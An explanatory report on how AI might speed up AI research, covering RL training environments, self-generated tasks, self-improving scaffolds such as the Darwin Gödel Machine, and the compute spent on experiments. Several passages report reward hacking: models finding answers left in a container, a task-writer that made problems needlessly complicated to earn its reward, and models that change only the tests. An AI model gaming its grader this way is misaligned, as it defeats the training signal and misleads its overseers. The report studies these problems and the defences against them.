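Coding environments are the easiest to build automatically. According to Kourabi and Patel, SWE-rebench, a collection of Python tasks, was built by filtering 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from public projects. Its tasks come from changes that programmers had accepted, solved a clearly described problem, and came with tests.

Next, to build the setting, a model reads each project's files and writes instructions for installing it in a container, a sealed-off copy of a computer system that can start from the same state for every attempt. Models practise on copies of websites because the live web does not reset between attempts, slows down automated visitors, and gives a grader no record of the right answer (Microsoft, 2026).

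As in the earlier bug-fix example, the programmers' own tests serve as the grader. SWE-rebench first checked these tests by running them before and after the real fix. It ended up with 21,336 tasks, less than 5 per cent of the changes it started with. A legal memo has no such tests, so an expert writes a rubric, a list of things a good answer must contain, and a model typically uses it to score the attempts.

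The builder also has to get the difficulty right. Many RL algorithms compare several attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing from the comparison if all of them succeed or all of them fail. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment companies for Epoch AI in early 2026. Several wanted models to pass a new task at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task when the pass rate reaches about 70 per cent.

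Finally, the builder has to prevent reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. In a coding task, for instance, the model may find the answer in a later version of the project that someone left in the container. The interviewees consistently called reward hacking a top concern, and one said that preventing it takes many rounds of checking.

AI systems already do most of the work of making training environments and data for ordinary coding tasks. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 coding tasks in nine programming languages, some from real pull requests and some with bugs that the developers added automatically. An AI agent removed ambiguous tasks and tests that didn't match their tasks.

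In other fields, people do more of the work. Brendan Foody runs Mercor, a company that hires experts to make training data. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, he describes a legal environment in which lawyers outline a realistic case, models help write the emails and documents, and the lawyers write the questions and rubrics. He says that if Anthropic's Fable had to write rubrics for its own mistakes, it might get half the criteria wrong, which would make the rubrics useless for training.

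| Step | Coding tasks | Office and professional tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a task | Programs filter past changes, or models add bugs | Experts, with help from models |
| Build the setting | Models install the software | Engineers copy applications and models fill them with documents |
| Write the grader | Mostly existing tests | Mostly experts, who write rubrics |
| Set the difficulty | Models attempt the task | Models attempt the task |
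| Prevent reward hacking | Models and people | Models and people |

Mercor earns its money from human expertise, so Foody has a reason to stress how much labs need it. But Kourabi and Patel also found in January 2026 that people wrote most rubrics. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a 2026 review, identifies a similar limit on tasks that a program can't check, where the training signal is only as good as the model that judges the answers.

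### What environments cost

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. A good copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost about $300,000, but one copy may support hundreds of tasks. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as shared ones. Coding was still in high demand, and the interviewees expected fast growth in office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

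Money was not the main constraint. One founder said that experts were fairly easy to find, but that managing them and checking their work was hard. A researcher worried that contractors hired for their expertise were getting a language model to do the job.

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), the founders of Mechanize argue that labs should pay for good tasks because training on them is so expensive. They expected an attempt at a typical task to take about 500,000 tokens within a year. At the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for Grok 4, and with 64 attempts per task, the cost is:

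500,000 × 64 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480

If a lab uses the task in five training runs, the compute costs $2,400. Saving a few hundred dollars on the task makes little sense if a worse task wastes that much compute. This conclusion suits Mechanize's business, since it sells environments. The price xAI charges customers also probably overstates a lab's compute cost. Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate for a hard software task is lower and much wider, at $10 to $1,000 per training run.

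The same arithmetic suggests that a lab with a fixed stock of chips could use AI to make tasks with very little compute. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compares four automated methods, each of which used 2.3 to 2.9 million tokens to make 100 working environments. That is under 30,000 tokens per environment, whereas 64 attempts at Mechanize's typical task would take 32 million. The tasks are not equally hard, but the gap is large enough that the compute needed to write tasks is unlikely to be the limit. A lab would waste far more compute by training on bad tasks.

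Mechanize's prediction that labs would move away from automatically generated tasks within about a year was only partly right. Foody says that Mercor's tasks now cost up to $10,000 and that some labs buy 50,000 tasks a month, but developers have also built huge collections of automatically generated tasks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining tasks built by the developers' own agents with tasks from vendors and open collections.

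Foody also reports that Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to nearly 5,000 people working full-time. Omitting this kind of work can bias estimates of r, the returns to research. A measure of research effort based on a lab's staff and compute, like the one Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI, leaves out the contractors who make the lab's data. If the contractors' work grew faster than the lab's staff, total effort grew faster than measured, and the estimate of r is too high.

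### Models that make their own tasks

*SWE-rebench* discarded most pull requests because they lacked suitable tests or a clear description. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *SWE-smith* by starting from working software and breaking it. They had an AI agent install 128 Python projects, then added bugs by asking a model to rewrite functions, making random changes to the code, or undoing past improvements. If a change broke at least one test, it became a task.

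This produced 50,137 tasks with about 20 hours of human work and $1,360, or less than 3 cents per task. That price includes written descriptions for only 10,000 of the bugs. Training on about 5,000 successful solutions raised the score of a model with 32 billion weights from about 7 to 40 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems.

But the solutions came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model that scored 58 per cent with the same scaffold. A frontier lab has no stronger model to copy, so Yang and colleagues showed that AI can make useful tasks cheaply, but not that a frontier model can use them to improve itself.

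Researchers also disagree about whether models learn as much from artificial bugs as from real ones. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that a model trained on SWE-smith did slightly worse than one trained on a much smaller set of real problems, and concludes that realistic data is inherently more effective. Yang and colleagues had found the reverse when they trained on 500 solutions from each collection. In their tests, how the bug was made mattered more. Bugs that came from a model rewriting a function from its description were about as useful for training as reversed real changes, while bugs that a model was asked to add were much less useful.

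In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both write small programming puzzles and solve them, without using a stronger model. For example, the model might write a program that doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, and then have to find a list that gives 20. Python runs the program to check the solution, so nobody has to supply the right answer.

The model also earns a reward for writing puzzles of the right difficulty. If it solves a puzzle in some of its attempts but not all, the reward is 1 minus the success rate. A puzzle it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one it always or never solves earns nothing.

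The average score on coding and maths tests rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. The 7-billion-weight model did better than similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen problems, and its maths improved even though it had practised only on code. However, the "zero data" in the title applies only to the RL, because all the models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code in pretraining.

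Puzzles like these come one at a time. In *Learning to Build the Environment*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model write environments, which are programs that can each produce any number of tasks and grade the answers. One program generates a list of numbers and adds up some of them. The solver sees the list and the total, and must find numbers in the list that add up to it. This is hard when the list is long, but creating the puzzle and checking an answer are both easy. A model can therefore write tasks that it cannot yet solve reliably.

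An environment had to pass several checks before the model could train on it:

- The code must run, and it must give the same result when it starts from the same random seed.
- The grader must accept the right answer and reject deliberately damaged ones.
- The model reviews the code three times, and a single rejection rules the environment out.
- The model must solve some of eight sample tasks, but not all of them.
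- The environment must differ enough from earlier ones.

Shi and colleagues started from ten example environments and tested the method on a small Qwen model that was already good at reasoning. Its average score rose from 72.4 to 74.8. The gain is small, but training on either a fixed set of public problems or a fixed set of hand-made environments lowered the score.

AI systems can also build environments more elaborate than puzzles. *SoftwareGym* (2026) describes AI systems that design, build and test whole desktop applications for a model to practise on. Training on examples from these applications raised the share of OSWorld tasks that a model completed within three tries from 41 to 57 per cent. OSWorld tests models on real software, which this model had not trained on.

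*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) is the closest of these experiments to AI research. AI agents take an existing machine learning problem, make up a similar one with its own data, and write the program that scores the results. Each dataset has only 50 to 200 examples, so attempts finish quickly. Training on these problems could teach a model to build and debug a training program, but probably not to judge which ideas will still work in a large training run.

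### Do the gains continue?

Most of these experiments were short, and gains often level off in longer ones. *Tool-R0* (2026) reports five rounds in which models wrote their own tasks to practise using software tools. The smaller models usually peaked around the third round, and some then got slightly worse. The largest, with 3 billion weights, was still improving after the fifth.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) investigated why the gains stop. They gave a model 3,323 maths problems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. For each problem the model hadn't solved, a second copy wrote an easier, related problem for practice. The second copy earned a reward for problems that were difficult but solvable, and it learned to get the reward by making problems needlessly complicated. Eventually more than 80 per cent of its problems required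 a proof that one of several statements was true, and they were no longer useful practice.

Bailey and colleagues then added a third copy, which scored the practice problems for relevance and clarity. With this guide, the model kept improving for 200 rounds. It passed the predicted ceiling of ordinary RL in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own predicted ceiling was 7 per cent higher. The model, which has 7 billion weights, ended up solving more of the problems than a model with 671 billion weights did in four attempts at each.

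The comparison with the larger model is less impressive than it sounds, because the small model had trained on these same problems and used 6.3 million attempts in total. People also still had to write the guide's instructions, which they did after a long trial run in which they checked the practice problems for flaws. But the experiment shows that a model can keep its own practice problems useful for much longer than earlier work suggested.

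AI systems may not be able to generate their own training data indefinitely without new information. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that a self-play loop stalls when it produces more data without giving the model more to learn. They suggest making the model larger, letting it reason for longer, or bringing in new material from outside. A lab with a fixed supply of chips could do little of the first two unless more efficient software freed up compute. It would have plenty of new material, though, because its AI researchers would keep producing new experimental results.

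### Would better environments speed up progress?

If labs have been training on poor environments, better ones might cause a sudden jump in capabilities. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt argues this is unlikely. He thinks better environments already drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements are needed just to keep progress on trend. People often think the advance they are working on is big enough to break the trend, but the trend is made up of such advances.

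He doesn't expect a sudden jump when AI systems learn to build good environments on their own, either. They will be able to help people with much of the work before they can do all of it, so the benefits should arrive gradually. He guessed that engineers take a few days to build a good new type of environment, and that in about three years AI might be able to do this mostly alone. He has since come to expect AI research to be automated sooner.

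Greenblatt thinks AI-made environments could cause accelerating progress, as could the rest of automated AI research, but he expects the effect to build up slowly. His argument is about the next few years, when the numbers of people and chips are both still growing, and does not rule out an explosion later. He also suspects that methods for making data go out of date faster than other software improvements. If so, part of each gain would have to be made again for later models, which would lower r.

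### What happens above the human level?

Tom Davidson analysed these problems in his September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks for Forethought. He distinguishes the quantity of data, its quality, and its coverage, meaning the range of skills a model can learn from it. More coding tasks at the same level would add quantity, and harder ones would add quality. Recordings of researchers deciding which experiment to run would add coverage, because labs have a lot of data on code but little on that kind of judgement.

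Davidson thinks that gaps in training coverage could significantly delay the automation of AI research. If skills learned through RL continue to transfer poorly to new tasks, a lab may have to build environments for most parts of a researcher's job. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, is more pessimistic. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he told Transformer that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. He expects many small delays to lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years.

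Davidson does not expect the quantity of data to be a serious problem once AI matches human researchers. Better software reduces both the data and the compute a model needs, and a lab can use the same data in many experiments. He is more concerned about the quality of data. So far, labs have mostly improved their data by copying what people know or have made. For example, OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Davidson's term for the best data that labs can easily get this way is the "human-quality ceiling".

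To get past the ceiling on data quality, AI systems would have to create better examples than any they had seen. They could spend a long time thinking about one problem and then train on the answer, or set problems that are easier to check than to solve. Davidson expects both to work, but more slowly and with more compute than copying experts. He adds that if progress hasn't slowed in fields where data is already close to the ceiling, the effect is probably small.

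Coverage would become a problem again when AI systems invented new techniques. Today's models understand the Transformer so well partly because people have explained it, discussed it and used it in programs millions of times. Nobody would have written about a technique an AI system had just invented. A person could learn it from a few papers, but language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person ever reads or hears. AI might therefore match human researchers on today's methods but fall behind them on its own inventions.

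Davidson calls this the paradigm tax. A lab could generate many examples for each new technique, or avoid the tax by developing models that learn from less data. One reader of the essay on Forethought's newsletter doubted that an explosion could begin before AI learned from data about as efficiently as people do. The reader argued that good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, so a system that needs huge amounts of data would always be out of date.

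### Could the handicap grow?

Davidson concludes that data problems would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Suppose AI would need four months to go from human level to somewhat better, and then one month to reach superintelligence. If a lack of human data makes each step take 50 per cent longer, the steps take six months and one and a half months, so the second still takes only a quarter as long as the first. He would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

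The arithmetic is right if the handicap is the same at every step, and it can also be tested with a handicap that grows. In the earlier example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so r is 1.5 and each doubling of efficiency takes 0.87 times as long as the last. In the last column of the table, the first doubling takes 50 per cent longer than it would without data problems, and the handicap is then multiplied by 1.2 at each step.

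| Doubling of efficiency | No data problem | Every step takes 50% longer | Handicap grows by a fifth each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 months | 9.0 months | 9.0 months |
| 2nd | 5.2 months | 7.8 months | 9.4 months |
| 3rd | 4.5 months | 6.8 months | 9.8 months |
| 5th | 3.4 months | 5.2 months | 10.7 months |
| 10th | 1.7 months | 2.6 months | 13.3 months |
| All ten together | 35 months | 52 months | 110 months |

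The constant handicap delays the explosion, but the growing one prevents it. The break-even growth rate is about 15 per cent per doubling, since 0.87 × 1.15 is about 1. In the Jones model, a steadily growing handicap has the same effect as a higher β, because it makes each improvement harder to find than the last. Growth at the break-even rate lowers r from 1.5 to 1.

The faster progress would otherwise accelerate, the more the handicap would have to grow to cancel the acceleration. On Chan and colleagues' estimate, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, so the handicap would have to grow by about 32 per cent per doubling. In Davidson's example, the second step is four times as fast as the first, so the handicap would have to quadruple between them. His conclusion is therefore safe if the explosion would be very fast without data problems, but much less safe if r is only a little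 above 1.

The handicap could well grow for a time, because each new technique would make a little more human data out of date, so each step would get less help from it than the one before. Once human data no longer helped at all, the handicap could stop growing, and progress could accelerate again if r was still above 1.

It could keep growing if tasks became harder to check as models improved. A program can check a proof of any difficulty but not whether a research plan is wise, and a model that judges such plans may miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote them. Longer tasks would also take more compute per attempt. Mechanize based its forecast on Epoch AI's finding that the length of attempts was growing about fivefold a year. But some of this difficulty is already included in the historical trend, and therefore in β, so only growth beyond the past rate would lower r further.

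There are also reasons to expect the handicap to shrink. Better learning methods would reduce the data each new technique needs, and stronger models might write better tasks and graders. In footnotes for Forethought, Davidson describes a case in which passing the human-quality ceiling speeds progress up. If data has been getting steadily harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, that increasing difficulty has already been slowing progress. Once AI passed the ceiling, the difficulty would stop increasing, and r would be higher than the historical figures imply. Davidson thinks a single slowdown at the ceiling is more likely, because making new knowledge is a different kind of work from collecting what people already have.

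## Do better scaffolds compound or give a one-time boost?

Improving a scaffold doesn't require a training run, so a model can write itself a better tool and then use that tool to write the next one. If each scaffold made the next one easier to find, this could be the fastest feedback loop available to a lab with a fixed stock of chips. But a scaffold mostly helps a model use abilities it already has, so the gains might stop once the model uses those abilities well.

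### What a scaffold does

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program puts late-night events on the wrong day. Given only the report, a model can do little more than guess at a fix. A simple scaffold gives the model two tools, one to run commands and one to read and edit files. The model writes a command to find the code that handles dates. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the model's context window, and the model then chooses its next step. This continues until the model submits a fix.

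METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes some more elaborate scaffolds. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, prompts the model to keep a to-do list as a kind of memory on long tasks. It also lets the model start subagents, which are further copies of the model, to search the code or plan. Triframe, one of METR's own scaffolds, has one copy of the model give advice before every action, while others propose actions and others rate the proposals. It then carries out the highest-rated proposal.

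A scaffold can also check the model's work. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an AI system wrote a scaffold that checks which files the model has changed. If the model has changed nothing or only the tests, the scaffold restores the original code and has the model try again, up to three attempts in all. Retries and parallel copies use extra inference compute, as longer reasoning does, so part of the gain from a scaffold may come from compute.

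### Gains in equivalent training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such gains by estimating how much more training compute a model would need to do equally well without the technique. For example, an agent scaffold called LATS let GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a set of programming problems. GPT-4 had used roughly ten times as much training compute, so the scaffold was worth more than a tenfold increase in compute.

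Most of the techniques they studied improved performance as much as training with more than 5 times the compute would, and many as much as training with more than 20 times the compute. The table gives a few examples, all from models that are now old.

| Technique | Equivalent increase in training compute | Inference compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser for answering questions | More than 13 times | About the same |
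| Prompt to reason step by step | More than 9 times | 10 times |
| LATS agent scaffold | More than 10 times | About 80 times |
| Second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 times | 200 times |

The last column matters to a lab with a fixed number of chips because, with LATS, the lab could run only about an eightieth as many tasks at once.

These figures come from other people's published results, which may favour benchmarks where a technique does especially well. They also apply only to particular tasks, whereas extra training compute usually improves a model more broadly. The gains from many scaffolds can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of training compute at all. A bare model cannot run code or browse the web, so no amount of training compute would let it match an agent that can.

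Gains from different techniques probably don't multiply. If they did, five techniques that each gave a 5-fold gain would together give a 3,125-fold gain. In AlphaCode, a coding system from 2022, six techniques combined gave only about a 6-fold gain. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish as developers add more techniques for the same task. They thought some techniques, such as generating many answers and submitting the most common one, might be "one time gains" because there may not be a much better way to choose an answer. They expected others, including agent scaffolds, to keep improving.

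### The same model in different scaffolds

Newer comparisons run one model in two scaffolds, which avoids the conversion to training compute. The largest difference comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the team that runs the benchmark's leaderboard, compares Claude Code with the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent. The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, also lists the cost of each run.

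| Model, from oldest to newest | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% for $100 | 47% for $66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% for $412 | 42% for $332 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% for $92 | 62% for $68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% for $169 | 78% for $87 |

Changing the scaffold almost doubled Opus 4.5's score and halved the cost, so extra inference compute cannot explain the gain. After the team corrected grading errors, the score in Claude Code rose to 95 per cent. Most of these results come from a single run on 45 tasks. Opus 4.5 gained 16 tasks, but Opus 4.1's nine-point drop in Claude Code was only four tasks and could easily be chance.

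METR found no such advantage for Claude Code. It measured Opus 4.5's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. It tested the model with Claude Code and with ReAct, a simple loop like the one in the calendar example, and gave both a budget of 8 million tokens. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7 per cent of the samples. For GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 per cent of the samples. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

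METR's tasks run without human help, which may have put Claude Code and Codex at a disadvantage because people normally use them interactively. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a task by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. METR also thought a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better. Repeating the test on newer models would be difficult. A METR researcher wrote, in a reply to the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, that Opus 4.6 was already beyond what METR's tasks could measure accurately.

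Since a basic loop did as well as Claude Code in METR's tests, CORE-Agent may have been holding Opus 4.5 back. The CORE-Bench team suggests that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. If so, much of the jump from 42 to 78 per cent came from dropping those instructions, which a lab can do only once. The team also suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code. In that case, part of the gain comes from the models' weights.

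### A test for compounding

Scaffold improvements accumulate if each version builds on the last, as when a programmer adds one useful tool after another, but they compound only if a better scaffold also makes the next improvement arrive sooner.

To test for compounding, researchers can run two searches with the same model, starting scaffold and compute budget. In one, each scaffold writes the next one. In the other, the original scaffold writes every new version. If the improvements compound, the first search should pull further and further ahead. Even then, progress would accelerate only if the scaffolds' ability to find improvements grew faster than the difficulty of finding them.

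Zhang and colleagues ran a version of this test with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which begins with a coding agent that has a tool for running commands and an editor that can only overwrite whole files. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent rewrites its own code while the model's weights stay fixed. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

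After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20 per cent. Its new editor could show selected lines and replace short passages. It also made several attempts at a problem and used another model to choose among them. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score on a sample of 50 problems rose from 14 to 38 per cent. The final score on all of Polyglot was 30.7 per cent, so the sample somewhat overstated the winning agent's performance.

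The researchers also ran three altered versions:

| Version | Which agent writes the new code | Which agent it modifies | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | The agent being modified | Any in the archive | 50% | 38% |
| Fixed writer | The original agent | Any in the archive | 39% | 28% |
| Greedy | The agent being modified | The best so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive | The agent being modified | The most recent working one | 23% | 14% |

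When a fixed writer produced the new agents, scores rose early and then levelled off. The full system, in which improved agents wrote their successors, kept improving. In the full system, 51 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent with the fixed writer. The improved agents were therefore better at producing working successors, which compounding requires.

However, the two searches had different budgets. The full system cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, whereas the fixed-writer version cost about $10,000. That is about $730 per point gained for the full system and $530 for the fixed writer, although later points are probably harder to gain. The better agents also used more inference compute. The archive mattered as much as self-modification. An agent that always modified the best version so far did no better than the fixed writer, partly because some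 of the final agent's ancestors scored worse than the versions they were built from.

Parts of the improvement process also stayed fixed. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the records of failed attempts and suggested changes, so the agents improved at carrying out suggestions but not at making them. The method for choosing agents from the archive didn't change either. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run. Their experiment is evidence that scaffold improvements can compound for a while, but it doesn't show that progress accelerated.

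### Other searches for better scaffolds

Some systems can also edit the procedure they use to improve themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two of them, Gödel Agent from 2024 and the newer Hyperagents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent together with all its descendants. This rating comes closer to testing for compounding than a benchmark score does, because an agent that is good at programming problems may still produce poor successors.

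Other researchers get good results without self-modification. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, write scaffolds for other models whose weights stayed fixed. For a text classification task, the search began with several existing scaffolds, the best of which scored 40.9 per cent. After 40 new candidates, it reached 48.6 per cent with less than a quarter as much text in the model's context. The search matched the final scores of earlier automatic methods within four trials. A maths scaffold from a separate search raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models that the search had not used.

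The search worked well largely because Claude Code could read the complete records of earlier attempts. The typical candidate scaffold scored 50 per cent when Claude Code had those records, but only about 35 per cent when it saw just the earlier code and scores. People designed the search to include the full records, and none of the new scaffolds made Claude Code better at finding the next one, so the gains accumulated but did not compound. Lee and colleagues think the method became practical only after coding agents improved greatly around early 2026. A new generation of models can therefore speed up the search for scaffolds, even if the scaffolds themselves don't.

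AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, works in a similar way but improves programs of many kinds. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic grader scores them, and the system uses the most successful versions to prompt further changes. A better program for scheduling jobs or multiplying matrices doesn't usually improve AlphaEvolve's own search. It does so only when it helps to train or run AlphaEvolve's models. This has happened at least once. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made an important kernel 23 per cent faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 per cent.

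### When a new model outgrows its scaffold

Gains from scaffolds and weights are hard to separate because a scaffold's value depends on the model inside it. Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their SWE-bench search, then ran the best agent from that search with a newer model.

| Model | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 59.5% |

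In the original scaffold, the newer model looked no better than the older one, but in the evolved scaffold it was 9.5 points better. The new model and scaffold together added 39.5 points, and there is no single correct way to divide that gain between them. If the lab changes the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 30 points and the model adds 9.5. If it changes the model first, the model appears to add nothing and the scaffold appears to add all 39.5.

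The best scaffold from the Polyglot search, by contrast, mainly helped o3-mini, the model used in the search. It more than doubled o3-mini's score, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. The scaffold may mostly have fixed problems that o3-mini had and the Claude models did not.

Models can also learn a scaffold's tricks in training. In 2023, prompting a model to reason step by step raised its scores on some benchmarks as much as using more than 9 times the training compute would have. Developers now use RL to train reasoning models to do this without the prompt. Cursor likewise inserted reminders while training Composer 2.5, which learned to choose the right tools without them.

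A scaffold's trick still helps when a later model learns it in training, but counting it twice would exaggerate progress. Suppose a scaffold makes an old model as good as one trained with 5 times the compute. The next model has learned most of the scaffold's tricks and, without the scaffold, is as good as one trained with 10 times the old model's compute. Adding the scaffold to the new model multiplies this gain by only 1.2, so the total gain is 12 times, not the 50 times from multiplying 5 by 10.

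Scaffolds could contribute to lasting progress by producing training data for later models. A scaffold helps a model solve harder problems, the lab trains the next model on the successful attempts, and people or AI systems then write a new scaffold for that model. Each scaffold may give a one-time gain, but the cycle can continue as long as new models can benefit from better scaffolds.

### Growth spurts

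In the growth-spurt model mentioned earlier, AI improves only one of two necessary processes. Cunningham and colleagues add the compute costs of the two together:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, so 1/A is the total compute needed. A₂ is the efficiency of the process that AI can improve. In the example below, that process initially uses 90 of the 100 units of compute, and AI repeatedly halves the amount it uses.

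| Halvings | Process AI can improve | Other process | Total | Overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 45 | 10 | 55 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 10 | 32.5 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 10 | 21.3 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 10 | 12.8 | 7.8 |
| No limit | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first halving raises overall efficiency by 82 per cent, but the fifth raises it by only 22 per cent.

Acceleration ends well before efficiency reaches its limit. In the earlier example of an automated lab, λ was 0.6 and β was 0.4, so r was 1.5 and progress accelerated. If the lab can improve only one process, and s is that process's share of total compute, the growth rate of overall efficiency rises only while

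0.6 × s − 0.4 − (1 − s) > 0

The first term is the benefit of a larger AI workforce, which grows more slowly because only part of each improvement reaches overall efficiency. The second is the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and the third is the shrinking importance of the process that AI can improve. Progress therefore accelerates only while this process uses more than 87.5 per cent of the compute.

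| Initial share of the process AI cannot improve | Acceleration ends when efficiency has risen | Maximum possible rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 2.5 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 12.5 times | 100 times |

With these values of λ and β, even a process that begins with 1 per cent of the compute stops the acceleration after a 12.5-fold gain, unless AI learns to improve that process too.

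AlphaEvolve's kernel illustrates the same limit. If making it 23 per cent faster cut training time by 1 per cent, the kernel took up only about a twentieth of that time. Even cutting its running time to zero would have saved only about 5 per cent.

Progress can also stall because a process is close to its best possible performance. If a kernel runs at 50 per cent of a chip's maximum speed, it can at most double in speed. Closing half the gap to the maximum raises it to 75 per cent, which makes the kernel 1.5 times as fast. Closing half the remaining gap raises it to 87.5 per cent, a further speedup of only 1.17 times. If the kernel accounts for 60 of every 100 hours of training, doubling its speed cuts the total to 70 hours, making training only 1.43 times as fast.

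The fixed weights in a search like the Darwin Gödel Machine play a similar role to the process that AI cannot improve. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WHALE*, tested what happens when both the weights and the scaffold can change. They alternated short periods of training with short searches for a better scaffold, using models with 2 billion and 4 billion weights. In maths, searching for a scaffold did almost nothing until a little training had improved the weights, after which the same kind of search began to work.

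Alternating between training and scaffold search beat either one alone by 7.7 to 24.4 points across maths, chess puzzles and question answering with a search tool. It also beat doing all the training before any scaffold search, by 9.2 points in maths and 5.3 in question answering. It overtook that approach after 49 per cent as many attempts in maths and 29 per cent as many in question answering. Improving each part made the other more useful, which could prolong a growth spurt. However, Kim and colleagues used the Meta-Harness method to find new scaffolds, so the small models they were training did not become better at searching for scaffolds themselves.

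## How far do experiments limit research?

A lab can test a new scaffold by running an existing model, but it usually has to train a model to test a new learning algorithm, dataset or RL recipe. Researchers can rarely tell whether such an idea will work without trying it. If these trial runs take a lot of compute, a million automated researchers sharing today's chips would spend much of their time waiting for results.

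### How much compute goes into trial runs

OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of this paid for the final training runs of models OpenAI released. To estimate the cost of training GPT-4.5, for example, Epoch AI assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. The $5 billion figure comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the last quarter.

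The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai published their spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared this spending with the estimated cost of the developers' final training runs.

| Developer | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
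| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model. Without its video models, the share falls to about 12 per cent.

Some of the remaining money paid for generating training data and for training models that the companies never released, rather than for experiments. Chips also sit idle more often during research than during a final training run, so experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

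In two open projects, most of the compute went to work other than the final training runs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that development, including failed runs and tests of different settings, took 82 per cent of the 8.3 million chip-hours used for Olmo 3, a family of open language models. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses the logs of 3,534 training runs for Moshi, a speech model from the French lab Kyutai, and finds that the final runs took less than 4 per cent of the compute.

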